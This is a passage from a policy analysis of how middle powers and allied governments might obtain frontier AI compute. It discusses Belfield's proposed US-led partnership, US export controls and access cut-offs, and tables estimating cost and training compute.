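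The operators and main customers may also be American. The gigafactory rules allow global cloud companies to be a site's main customers, and Open Future notes that the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. This makes commercial sense, since European demand may be too small to fill the sites at first. However, a gigafactory rented to Microsoft would provide little compute for a European training run. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four fifths of those partners were American.

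The UAE got access partly by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. In a dispute, it could in principle seize the chips on its territory, and they would keep working for a while. But Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, and the US would be unlikely to license newer chips to a government that had seized earlier ones.

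In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also cut off access to models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, including customers in allied countries. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. A country that relied on these models would have lost them even if it had its own data centres, though it could have used those data centres to run an open-weight model instead.

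### A partnership led by the United States

Middle powers could instead join the United States in a single project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, publicly released in 2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and AI companies. Its members might include the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and OpenAI. The partners would together build large computing clusters and carry out frontier training runs, eventually including those for AGI.

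Belfield's main argument for pooling budgets is that each generation of models costs about ten times as much as the last. The table gives his estimates for GPT-4 and his predictions for later generations, in 2023 dollars.

| Generation | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $10 million to $100 million | 10,000 | $100 million to $1 billion |
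| GPT-5, 2025 | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $100 million to $1 billion | 100,000 | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| GPT-6, 2028 | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | $1 billion to $10 billion | 1 million | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| GPT-7, 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | $10 billion to $100 billion | 10 to 30 million | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| GPT-8, after 2030 | 9 × 10²⁹ | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 100 million | over $1 trillion |

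The names stand for steps in scale, and OpenAI's actual models have not followed them. His cost estimates have been fairly accurate. A cost of $40 billion for one gigawatt is within his range for a GPT-6 cluster, which he also expected to draw a gigawatt. But he expected that scale in 2028, and the largest runs have probably already reached the low end of it.

Belfield thought that a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest corporations, so governments would have reason to share the cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have since planned to invest over $720 billion in 2026 alone, so the US government needs allied money less than he expected.

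The United States still depends on suppliers in allied countries. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes most of the leading chips in Taiwan, and other essential suppliers are in Japan and South Korea. The United States could not replace ASML or TSMC quickly at any price. Belfield counts British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia as further allied contributions.

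He also thinks a joint project would be safer. It would have a clear lead, and therefore more time to test its systems before deploying them. Several governments would know when a training run was about to start, which would make a secret or reckless decision harder and might reassure China. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties, and ranks the allied project first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the allied project's last place on feasibility could outweigh its other rankings.

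### Sharing control, sites and results

Belfield considers giving members votes but expects the US government to make the decisions and consult its partners. Members would influence those decisions mainly by threatening to leave. The strength of that threat depends on what a member contributes. The Netherlands could withhold the next generation of chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan the next generation of chips. A country that had mostly contributed money would have a weaker threat, because the money would already have been spent on a cluster in America. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, which would make them reluctant to use their leverage.

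Every member would also like to host some of the clusters. Belfield would put them all in the United States, under American security, because a distributed project would be less efficient and harder to protect. In an experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate locations. Epoch AI's work on linking American data centres suggests that fast enough connections could remove much of this slowdown.

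The EU expects to spread its sites across at least seven member states. One bid, from Nokia and four other companies, would divide one gigafactory among Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Spreading out the compute probably makes it easier to get national contributions, but harder to do one very large training run.

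Belfield suggests two ways to share the finished model. Members could use it over a network while the weights stay in America, but this would leave them open to another cut-off like the one in June. Or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would give thieves more places to steal them from. Members would also have to agree on when a model was aligned well enough to release. More governments could object to a dangerous release, but each would also have its own reasons to want the model early.

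The allies could try to build a frontier project without the United States. Their combined GDP is about $38 trillion, so if they spent 0.8% of it, the share of US GDP that Apollo took at its peak, they would spend about $300 billion a year. This is more than the United States could spend at the same share. If world supply were fixed at 30 million H100-equivalents a year and nobody else cut spending, the allies could buy about 7 million of them, as many as OpenAI will probably have at the end of 2026. Most of these chips would be American designs, so Washington could refuse to grant export licences. Belfield regards such a project as very much a second choice, useful mainly as a bargaining threat.

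### What middle powers could obtain

The runs in the table use half the chips at 40% utilisation. Only the UAE's 200 megawatts could plausibly be ready around the end of 2026.

| | Money | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Largest run, 100 days | The same run over nine months | Runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom with one gigawatt | $10 billion to $19 billion a year in rent | 1.2 million | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | money the government will commit |
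| EU gigafactories, from 2028 | €30 billion in total, about €2 billion of it firm | 1 to 1.5 million | 1.7 × 10²⁷ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | money that governments and investors will commit |
| UAE, first 200 megawatts | $148 billion in AI investment since early 2024 | 240,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | US-licensed chips, then power |
| Allies without the United States | $300 billion a year at Apollo's peak share | 7 million after one year | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | US-licensed chips |

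A partnership that included the United States would at first have little more compute than an American project alone, because five American companies already own most of the world's AI chips. The allies would contribute later, through new factories and power supply.

Of the actors considered so far, only Britain and the EU are clearly limited more by the money they have committed than by the supply of chips. Both could afford a gigawatt of compute, but neither has funded one. Their governments may doubt that AGI is near, or may expect to buy access from American companies when it arrives. In either case, the incentive assumption has so far fit them poorly.
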